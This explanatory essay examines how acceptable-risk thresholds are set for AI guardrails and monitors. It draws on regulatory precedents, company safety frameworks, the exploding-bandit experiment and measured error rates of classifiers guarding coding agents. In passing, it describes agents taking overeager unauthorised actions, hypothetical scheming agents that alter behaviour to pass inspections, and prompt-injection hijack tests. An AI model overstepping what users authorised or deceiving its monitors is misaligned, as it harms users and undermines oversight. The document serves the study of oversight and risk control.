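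Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, especially when the harm would fall on outsiders. This comparison seems right, but regulators have biases too. People blame a regulator for allowing a disaster but rarely for blocking a useful command, so it may accept too many false vetoes. A national regulator also answers to its own citizens, while an AI system can do harm anywhere. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note that a rich country might withstand damage to infrastructure that would be catastrophic elsewhere.

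### Consent and harm to third parties

When only one person bears a risk, that person's consent can be enough to set the acceptable probability of harm. For example, a photographer may accept a 5% risk that an agent will lose her own pictures while reorganising them, without anyone else's approval.

The customers in the database example may have accepted the company's terms, but those terms are unlikely to mention a veto threshold. A customer who objects can't choose a stricter threshold for her own records, because a command that deletes the table deletes everyone's. The table may also hold details of people who never dealt with the company, such as gift recipients. Requiring everyone's consent would be impractical, since one refusal among a million people would stop the agent for all the others.

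Harm to third parties also changes the cost calculation. The earlier threshold of 0.1% came from weighing a $50 false veto against the company's own loss of $49,950. If 1,000 customers would also lose $450 each, the total loss is $499,950 and the threshold falls to 0.01%. A company that counts only its own loss therefore accepts a probability of harm ten times as high as the total loss justifies. If the law makes it compensate the customers, it has a reason to adopt the lower threshold without a regulator choosing the number.

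Compensation works only up to the amount the company can pay. A company with $1 million to lose will treat a $1 billion harm as a $1 million harm, so it will accept a probability of harm about a thousand times too high. Money also can't compensate people who have died, so for the largest harms, someone accountable to the people at risk has to set a limit beforehand.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators chose their numbers

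Regulators in other fields have set such limits for decades. In a 1988 advisory circular, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised that failures preventing "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Koessler and colleagues.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public on the safety goals it published in 1983. It compared nuclear power with coal, the competing source of electricity, and set separate goals for individuals within one mile of a plant and for the population within 50 miles. The commission uses these goals mainly to judge whether plants need new safety requirements, rather than to approve individual operations.

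The UK Health and Safety Executive looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving when it considered how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. The UK scheme described earlier requires operators to reduce any risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues trace this principle to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, so it came from Parliament, while regulators set the numerical limits. Critics complain that the principle is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

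These comparisons are open to challenge. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but someone who lives beside a reactor may not have chosen it or benefited from it, so the risk that drivers accept is a poor guide to the risk the neighbour would accept. Comparing nuclear power with coal assumes that the risks of coal were acceptable.

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. That may be why so many of them limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. Limits for larger accidents vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in the UK to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

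### Why the figures do not transfer directly to AI

A flight-hour has no obvious equivalent in an agent's work, and the aviation limit would depend heavily on which unit was chosen. If one hour of work counted as a flight-hour and the agent ran 1,000 commands in that time, the limit would allow each command a risk of about one in a trillion. If each command counted as a flight-hour, the allowed risk per command would be a thousand times higher, or about one in a billion.

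Aviation and nuclear engineers can also support their estimates better than AI developers yet can. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers can instead break a disaster down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of this method. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that the method relies on knowing in advance how a system can fail. This is possible for reactors and aircraft, but not for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended environments. A scheming AI agent might also change its behaviour to pass an inspection, which a mechanical part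 such as a turbine blade can't do.

Even with equally good estimates, limits set for other industries would reflect those industries' benefits. A comparison between reactors and coal plants can't show how much risk is worth taking for faster drug discovery. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI's benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's, in which case regulators would have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly.

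Some methods for setting risk limits transfer to AI better than the limits themselves. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A chatbot guardrail could similarly use a lower threshold when the user is a child.

### Limits on releasing a model

Existing AI laws define the severity of harm more precisely than its acceptable probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both define catastrophic risk using severity thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no number.

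The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm. Its second draft, from December 2024, asked for conditions under which development would stop because safeguards could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level". Jackson and colleagues report that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and that experts disagree on its meaning. This leaves regulators with qualitative descriptions and competing methods.

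Company frameworks are no more precise. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Anterola and colleagues compared what three of them had published on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't quantify it. OpenAI's describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

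That April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk and added safeguards. Although Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, it triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

A written threshold doesn't guarantee a clear verdict either. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that "significantly help" certain groups create new chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company wrote that many existing models already gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. It thought that reading missed the risk it cared about, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may be right that the wording was poor, but it wrote the threshold, tested the model and decided what the threshold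 meant, so outsiders have little way to tell a sensible correction from a convenient one. California's law doesn't solve this problem because, according to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for falling short of a shared minimum.

### Proposals for shared limits

In an early proposal, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help decide which capabilities require more safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base decisions on directly. In the longer term, they wanted regulators to set the acceptable level.

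Raman and colleagues put more weight on outside control from the start. They cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk, though the public may not accept the same things experts prefer. They also recommend wide safety margins, such as setting a limit halfway to the abilities of a human expert. They argue that some limits should apply regardless of a model's guardrails, since attackers could easily get around nearly all guardrails in early 2025. Under such a rule, even a very good harm-predicting guardrail would not help a company get permission to release a dangerous model.

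The two proposals appear to differ on whether benefits can justify risk. Raman and colleagues say that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit could justify them. Koessler and colleagues, responding to a similar view, argue that benefits should always count when someone is choosing the limit but shouldn't excuse a breach of it. Their distinction is persuasive because a limit of exactly zero on the risk of biological attack would rule out most biology textbooks, so anyone who chooses a higher limit has already decided that some benefits are worth some risk.

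Anterola and colleagues try to measure the harm from releasing a model on a common scale. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, first without AI and then with it. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $18 million, $8 million of it due to the model.

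For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they estimate that unrestricted public access through an online interface would add about $68 billion in harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in the Californian law. To stay below that benchmark, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Keeping the model inside the company was the only option that clearly did so.

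These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and yearly cybercrime losses, which they set at $500 billion, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. Removing all the harm from phishing and other common attacks, where defensive AI may help most, would still leave about $18 billion in harm. For public access to pass, their estimate of AI's contribution would have to be about 68 times too high at the central baseline, or about 14 times too high at the lowest. A 14-fold error is easier to imagine because the inputs are guesses.

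The $1 billion benchmark is also borrowed from Californian legislators, who used it to describe the severity of a single incident. Anterola and colleagues instead use it as a yearly total across many attacks, most of them small. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure as a rough reference. Nobody has yet asked the public whether it would accept $1 billion of expected harm a year from releasing a model.

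### From a release to a single command

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about releasing a model but not determine them. Those decisions are few and large, and people have time to discuss each one. A guardrail may make thousands of decisions an hour, and it has to apply its threshold immediately. The people who choose that threshold can still follow the recommendation by considering other evidence before they set it.

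The company thresholds described above apply to a model's capabilities, so a guardrail can't use them to decide whether to approve a particular command. The 2026 design does include a limit on single answers, the excess-risk trigger *a*. Bengio and colleagues require only that *a* be zero or more and that designers choose it conservatively.

A public body could set a limit on the total risk and leave companies to work out the limit for each command. Suppose a regulator allows a 1% chance per year that agents using a certain guardrail will expose a million people's records. If 100 companies each run 1,000 commands a day, they run 36.5 million a year in total. Divided equally, the regulator's limit would allow each command a risk of about 1 in 3.7 billion, and no neural network is likely to estimate such a small probability reliably.

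The companies could make the task easier by restricting what their agents can reach. If only one command in 10,000 had access to enough data to cause the harm, the same total would allow each of those commands a risk of about 1 in 365,000. The regulator wouldn't need to know about individual databases, and the companies wouldn't choose how much risk the public bears. But somebody would have to check that the other commands had no such access.

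### Deliberation, standards and adjustable settings

Public deliberation could give a limit more legitimacy, and it can change what people count as harm. A November 2024 draft by Raman and colleagues focused on malicious use of AI capabilities. After a workshop and written comments, they broadened it to cover other harms, such as large-scale discrimination. The participants came from universities, industry, civil society and government, so this isn't evidence of what the wider public would choose.

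The main objection to deliberation is that most people have no settled view on whether the acceptable risk should be one in a million or one in ten million. Organisers could instead ask about consequences, such as how many days of delayed security patches people would accept to prevent one large loss of records. Technical staff could then calculate the threshold from the answers. This would give them considerable influence over the result, so they should publish the calculation.

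Standards bodies are better suited to deciding how to measure risk. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger extra safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate on the simulated network attack is above zero. They intend this rule to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the interval they chose, a single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

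The number of attempts therefore affects how strict the rule is. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and escaping the rule, but only a 0.6% chance of failing all 100. A standards body could fix the number of attempts and the computing budget for everyone. The main objection to giving it more power is that companies can afford to send experts to its meetings and the people at risk usually can't. A technical committee could then decide how much danger the public must accept, even though it appears to be deciding only how to run a test.

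Adjustable settings would let users choose a threshold within fixed limits. For example, an engineer might choose any threshold C from 0.1% to 10% for the loss of her own working files, while the limit for harm to customers stays at 0.01%. The settings could reflect differences in what people value, and a user tired of false vetoes could reduce them without putting customers at greater risk.

Few harms affect only the user. Losing a user's working files could destroy the only copy of a customer's order, and small risks to others add up across users. Whoever sets the outer limit on users' settings should therefore start from the total risk and assume that many users will choose the most permissive setting. A stricter setting isn't always safer for others. A doctor who lowers the threshold to avoid needless treatment could block a warning that a patient has sepsis. In such cases, the outer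 limit should also restrict how cautious a user can make the guardrail.

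## How do the settings trade false vetoes against missed harms?

Raising the veto threshold C reduces false vetoes, but the guardrail will then miss more harms. In a hypothetical month of database work, an agent proposes a million commands, about 100 of which would destroy records the company needs. The guardrail accurately forecasts a 50% risk for 100 commands, a 0.4% risk for 10,000, and a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the rest.

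| Veto threshold C | Harms caught | Harms missed | False vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10,010 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 999,900 |

A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of harms caught against the share of harmless commands vetoed for every value of C. Changing C only moves the guardrail along this curve. Lowering C from 10% to 0.1% catches 40 more harms and adds 9,960 false vetoes, or about 250 per extra harm. At the earlier costs of $50 for a false veto and $49,950 for a missed harm, this is worthwhile, because each extra harm caught saves $49,950 and adds only about $12,500 in false vetoes. Vetoing everything would also catch the last ten harms, but at a cost of nearly $5 million each.

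A better predictor can reduce both errors. If the guardrail could read the code of every program that uses the database, it might flag only 200 commands, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Vetoing those 200 would miss 5 harms and cause 105 false vetoes, both lower than in the row for C = 0.1%.

More data can have a similar effect on a guardrail that uses a set of hypotheses. In the system that Löhr and colleagues built, the set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the best estimate is within a limit. The limit is log(1/α) divided by the amount of similar training data, where α is the plausibility cutoff. A designer with twice as much similar data can therefore lower the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001, which is far more cautious, without widening the set.

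### When harm is rare

With C at 0.1%, the guardrail in the example catches 90% of harms and vetoes 1% of harmless commands. Only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful. For every 10,000 commands, the guardrail catches 0.9 harms on average and makes about 100 false vetoes, so more than 99% of its vetoes are false.

C can still be well chosen, because the 100 false vetoes cost $5,000 and catching 0.9 harms saves about $45,000. Even if every forecast is accurate, a guardrail with C at 0.1% can issue as many as 999 false vetoes for each harm it catches, because it vetoes commands with a risk as low as 1 in 1,000. The general limit is (1 − C)/C, which equals the ratio of the two costs if C comes from the cost formula.

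An auditor can use this limit to check a guardrail without seeing its forecasts. With C at 10%, accurate forecasts should lead to no more than about nine false vetoes per harm caught. A guardrail that makes a hundred false vetoes per harm caught is overstating the risks. A guardrail that compares the worst-case harm probability with C will often fail this check, because its estimate is supposed to be at least as high as the true risk. The check requires someone to try the vetoed commands on a copy of the database.

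The miss rate is also hard to measure because harm is rare. A sample of 10,000 ordinary commands would contain about one harmful command, which is too few to estimate the rate. Developers therefore tend to measure false vetoes on ordinary traffic and missed harms on a separate collection of dangerous examples, so the measured miss rate depends heavily on which examples they choose.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

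Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 veto rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each present or absent at random, and the agent can see them. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable. Each reward is evidence about the hidden list, and therefore about the other arms.

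The machine explodes if a reward exceeds the average reward of the best arm. An explosion kills the agent and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. The best arm causes an explosion on half of all pulls, an arm that averages one point less on about 16%, and an arm that averages two points less on about 2.3%. The agent chooses at random but favours arms that it expects to give high rewards.

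Four guardrails compare different figures with C:

| Guardrail | Figure it compares with C |
|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true harm probability, calculated from the hidden list |
| Posterior average | The harm probability averaged over all 1,024 lists |
| Largest product | The harm probability under the list with the largest product of posterior and harm probability |
| Worst case | The highest harm probability in the plausible set, for a given α |

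If a guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends without a death. The largest-product rule comes from the theorem about independent observations. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem's assumptions fail here, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and because different lists can describe the same machine.

The experiment compared average rewards and deaths over 10,000 episodes at different values of C. The cheating guardrail prevented all deaths when C was small enough, but at C = 10% its agent had a moderately high chance of dying. Each arm's average reward is a whole number, so a C of 10% allows only arms at least two points below the best, with a risk of 2.3% or less per pull. But 25 pulls at 2.3% give a 44% chance of an explosion. The posterior-average guardrail also had no deaths at small values of C, and slightly more deaths than the cheating guardrail at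 larger values.

The results for the worst-case guardrail depended on α. With α near zero, it vetoed almost everything. All 1,024 lists then start in the plausible set, and for nearly any arm, at least one list makes an explosion likely. The episode ends once the guardrail has rejected every arm, so the agent never collects the rewards that would have ruled out the alarming lists and made the guardrail less cautious.

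With α near 1, the guardrail missed harms. Before the first pull, all posteriors are equal, and the rule keeps about 1/α lists, or ten at an α of 0.1 and only one at an α of 1. The program's tie-breaking determines which lists it keeps, so the true list has about a 1% chance of being in the set at an α of 0.1. Later rewards improve the ranking, but Bengio and colleagues found that at large α the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from truly dangerous actions.

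Intermediate values of α performed much like the posterior average, probably because two errors offset each other. Dropping improbable lists lowers the estimate, and taking the maximum over the remaining lists raises it.

A middling α is still not as safe as the theorem suggests. The theorem guarantees that the true list stays in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α/prior, which here is 1 − 1,024α. That is about 90% at an α of 0.0001 and 49% at 0.0005, and it falls to zero just below 0.001. Any α low enough to give a guarantee also keeps all 1,024 lists in the set at the start, which leads the guardrail to veto almost everything. In this game, then, a designer could hardly have both the guarantee and a useful agent. The game was also unusually favourable, because the posteriors were exact and the true list was certain to be among the hypotheses.

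### Error rates of classifiers in use

AI companies already run another kind of guardrail on real traffic, in which an AI model judges whether to block an answer or an action. These guardrails show how large the trade-off is in practice and how people react to vetoes, but their error rates don't indicate which α to use, because the models don't calculate a posterior over hypotheses or a worst case.

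Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured false vetoes on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

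The fast filter alone vetoed 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false vetoes to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 1 real action in 10,000 were overeager, the fast filter alone would catch about 10 more harms per million actions than both stages together, but it would add about 81,000 false vetoes, or roughly 7,800 per extra harm caught. The second stage is therefore worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than 7,800 times as bad as a false veto. If overeager actions were ten times as common, that threshold would fall to about 780.

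The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harms that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. A worst-case guardrail might catch more of these actions, because it would often remain plausible that the user had not agreed. For the same reason, it would also block many actions that users wanted.

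*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, summarises a test with much worse results, in which 128 scenarios produced 253 actions. An AI judge labelled each action, with some human checking. The guardrail missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and vetoed 22 of 111 authorised ones (about 20%). The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it measures performance on borderline cases rather than typical work.

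Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies 64 misses. No threshold could have caught the other 51 missed actions, because earlier rules allowed them before they reached the classifier. For example, Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check.

OpenAI uses a reviewer agent to decide whether its coding agent, Codex, may take actions outside an isolated environment. In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests and rejected 0.9%. The rejections made up 0.07% of all actions, including those that needed no review, and a developer could make a guardrail look less obtrusive by reporting only this lower figure. OpenAI judged the reviewer against requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

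Classifiers that screen chat answers have lower rates of false vetoes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its "constitutional classifiers" cut the success rate of adversarial prompts from 86% to 4.4%, with no statistically significant rise in refusals on ordinary traffic. Even a rise too small to detect in a sample can affect many people. United Nations University puts the false positive rate of this earlier system at 0.38% of production queries. At that rate, a service with 10 million queries a day would wrongly block 38,000 of them.

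*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor system that refused 0.05% of queries in production traffic. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier system evaluated answers in isolation. Anthropic says the new system is also harder to bypass. If so, the extra context improved the whole trade-off curve instead of reducing one type of error by increasing the other.

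| Guardrail | Reported by | False vetoes | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only | Anthropic | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions | 6.6% of 52 overeager actions, 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic leaks |
| Claude Code, both stages | Anthropic | 0.4% of the same actions | 17% and 5.7% |
| Claude Code, borderline cases | besthub.dev | 19.8% of 111 authorised actions | 81.0% of 142 unauthorised actions |
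| Codex reviewer | OpenAI | 0.9% of requests for review rejected | Measured on partly synthetic cases |
| Chat classifiers, earlier version | Anthropic and United Nations University | 0.38% of production queries | 4.4% of adversarial prompts |
| Chat classifiers, newer version | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.05% of production traffic refused | No comparable rate |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their samples and definitions differ too much. For example, the same Claude Code guardrail misses 5.7%, 17% or 81% of dangerous cases, depending on which cases the test includes.

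A low rate of harm may also come from the agent rather than its guardrail. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios that used hidden instructions to try to hijack a coding agent. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded with the guardrail on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the guardrail off, so the guardrail had little left to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of what a guardrail can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on.

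Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for attacks that the Claude Code guardrail missed. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation. But without a matching figure for false vetoes, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better prediction and how much from stricter blocking.

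### Setting the threshold from labelled data

Conformal risk control, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, sets a threshold to meet a target error rate. To control missed harms, a designer collects examples of harmful actions and runs the guardrail on them. The designer then picks the highest C that satisfies

(misses + 1) / (examples + 1) ≤ target miss rate.

The extra 1 allows for the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet. If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the examples, the probability that the guardrail misses it is at most the target.

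With 52 examples and a target of 5%, the designer must choose a C at which the guardrail misses at most one example. A target of 1% is impossible to meet this way, because the formula gives 1/53, or 1.9%, even with no misses. The designer would have to veto everything or collect at least 99 examples in total. A target of 0.1% would require at least 999.

This method needs no prior, and the truth doesn't have to be among the hypotheses. It works even with a predictor whose probabilities are badly wrong, although reaching the target may then require vetoing most harmless actions. The method is still related to worst-case rules. Andrews and Chen note that Kiyani and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar link between loss limits and worst cases for conformal prediction, the family of methods that includes conformal risk control.

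The condition that the next action comes from the same source as the examples is hard to meet. Replacing an agent with a newer model changes the source, and a scheming agent would look for actions unlike any of the examples. The worst-case theorem, by contrast, covers every possible action if its own conditions hold. The conformal guarantee is an average, so a 5% miss rate could mean that the guardrail catches every dangerous deletion but misses half of the rarer leaks. For harms that have never happened, there are no real examples to collect.

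### Safer alternatives

A false veto does less damage if the agent can find another way to do its task. When the Claude Code guardrail blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Anthropic says a false veto then requires a single retry, and the agent usually finds an alternative. OpenAI also reports that Codex often recovers by itself after a rejection.

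Cheaper false vetoes justify a stricter threshold. If a retry costs 5 cents instead of $50, and a missed harm still costs $49,950, the cost-based threshold falls from 0.1% to about one in a million. But retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a guardrail misses 17% of harmful actions and an agent proposes three harmful versions of a step, there is a 43% chance that the guardrail misses at least one, assuming the results are independent. Anthropic limits this risk by stopping the agent after three vetoes in a row or 20 in a session and asking a person. If nobody is available, the program ends the session.

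### Asking a person

The earlier cost example included an administrator who reviewed a command for $10 and never made a mistake, but real reviewers can be much less reliable. For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's guardrail blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

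The guardrail blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the guardrail had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Review isn't worth $10 if the reviewer catches 13.6% of harms. It is then cheaper than release only if the risk is above about 0.15%, and cheaper than a veto only if the risk is below about 0.09%, so no risk satisfies both conditions. If the reviewer caught 90% of harms, review would be the best option for risks between about 0.02% and 0.8%.

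The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. An engineer who gets one question a week about her own live database would probably do better than the testers did. But among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the guardrail. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

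Repeated requests make reviewers less careful, a problem known as alarm fatigue or approval fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even the fresh testers missed about 83%, so fatigue is only part of the problem. People may pay more attention to requests that are rarer and more important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands, though most of those commands are probably harmless.

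Alarm fatigue can cause a stricter threshold to prevent fewer harms. In the month of database work, suppose an engineer must approve or reject every command the guardrail flags. With C at 10%, she gets 100 requests, reads them carefully and recognises 90% of the 50 harms among them, so she stops 45. With C at the stricter setting of 0.1%, she gets 10,100 requests. If she now recognises only 40% of the 90 harms among them, she stops 36.

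Users can also switch the guardrail off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A guardrail that catches 90% of harms but runs in only three quarters of sessions catches 67.5% overall, if harm is equally common in all sessions. One that catches 80% and that nobody switches off would prevent more. OpenAI made this choice for a code-review tool, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that are slow or noisy.

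Asking staff for approval less often is more promising than forbidding them to switch the guardrail off, which wouldn't make them read the requests. OpenAI says that Codex sessions with its reviewer agent stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. With fewer requests, people have more time for each one, but they may also assume that a dangerous command would never have reached them.

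### A mentor for a pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across a set of plausible world models. A setting like α controls the size of the set. Such a cautious agent has little reason to try anything new, so to keep it learning, Cohen and Hutter let it hand control to a mentor, who could be a person or a program already known to be safe.

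In the exploding-bandit game, the worst-case guardrail with a low α rejected every arm and ended the episode before the agent had learned anything. A mentor could have reduced these false vetoes by supplying evidence, without anyone raising α. If the mentor had pulled a few safe arms, the rewards would have ruled out many of the alarming lists, and the guardrail could have started to allow those arms.

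Cohen and Hutter prove that if this agent is pessimistic enough, then with a probability as close to one as the designers choose, it won't cause a kind of event that has never happened before. They also prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over control tends to zero.

The proofs assume that the true world model is in the agent's model class, as the worst-case theorem does, and the agent they describe would need far more computation than any real system has. "Eventually" could also mean a very long time, during which the mentor does much of the work, so the agent may not suit a company that wants to save its engineers' time. The mentor must also be safe, because the agent learns which events have precedents from what the mentor does. If the mentor is an administrator who routinely deletes tables without checking the backups,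 the agent will have precedents for doing the same.
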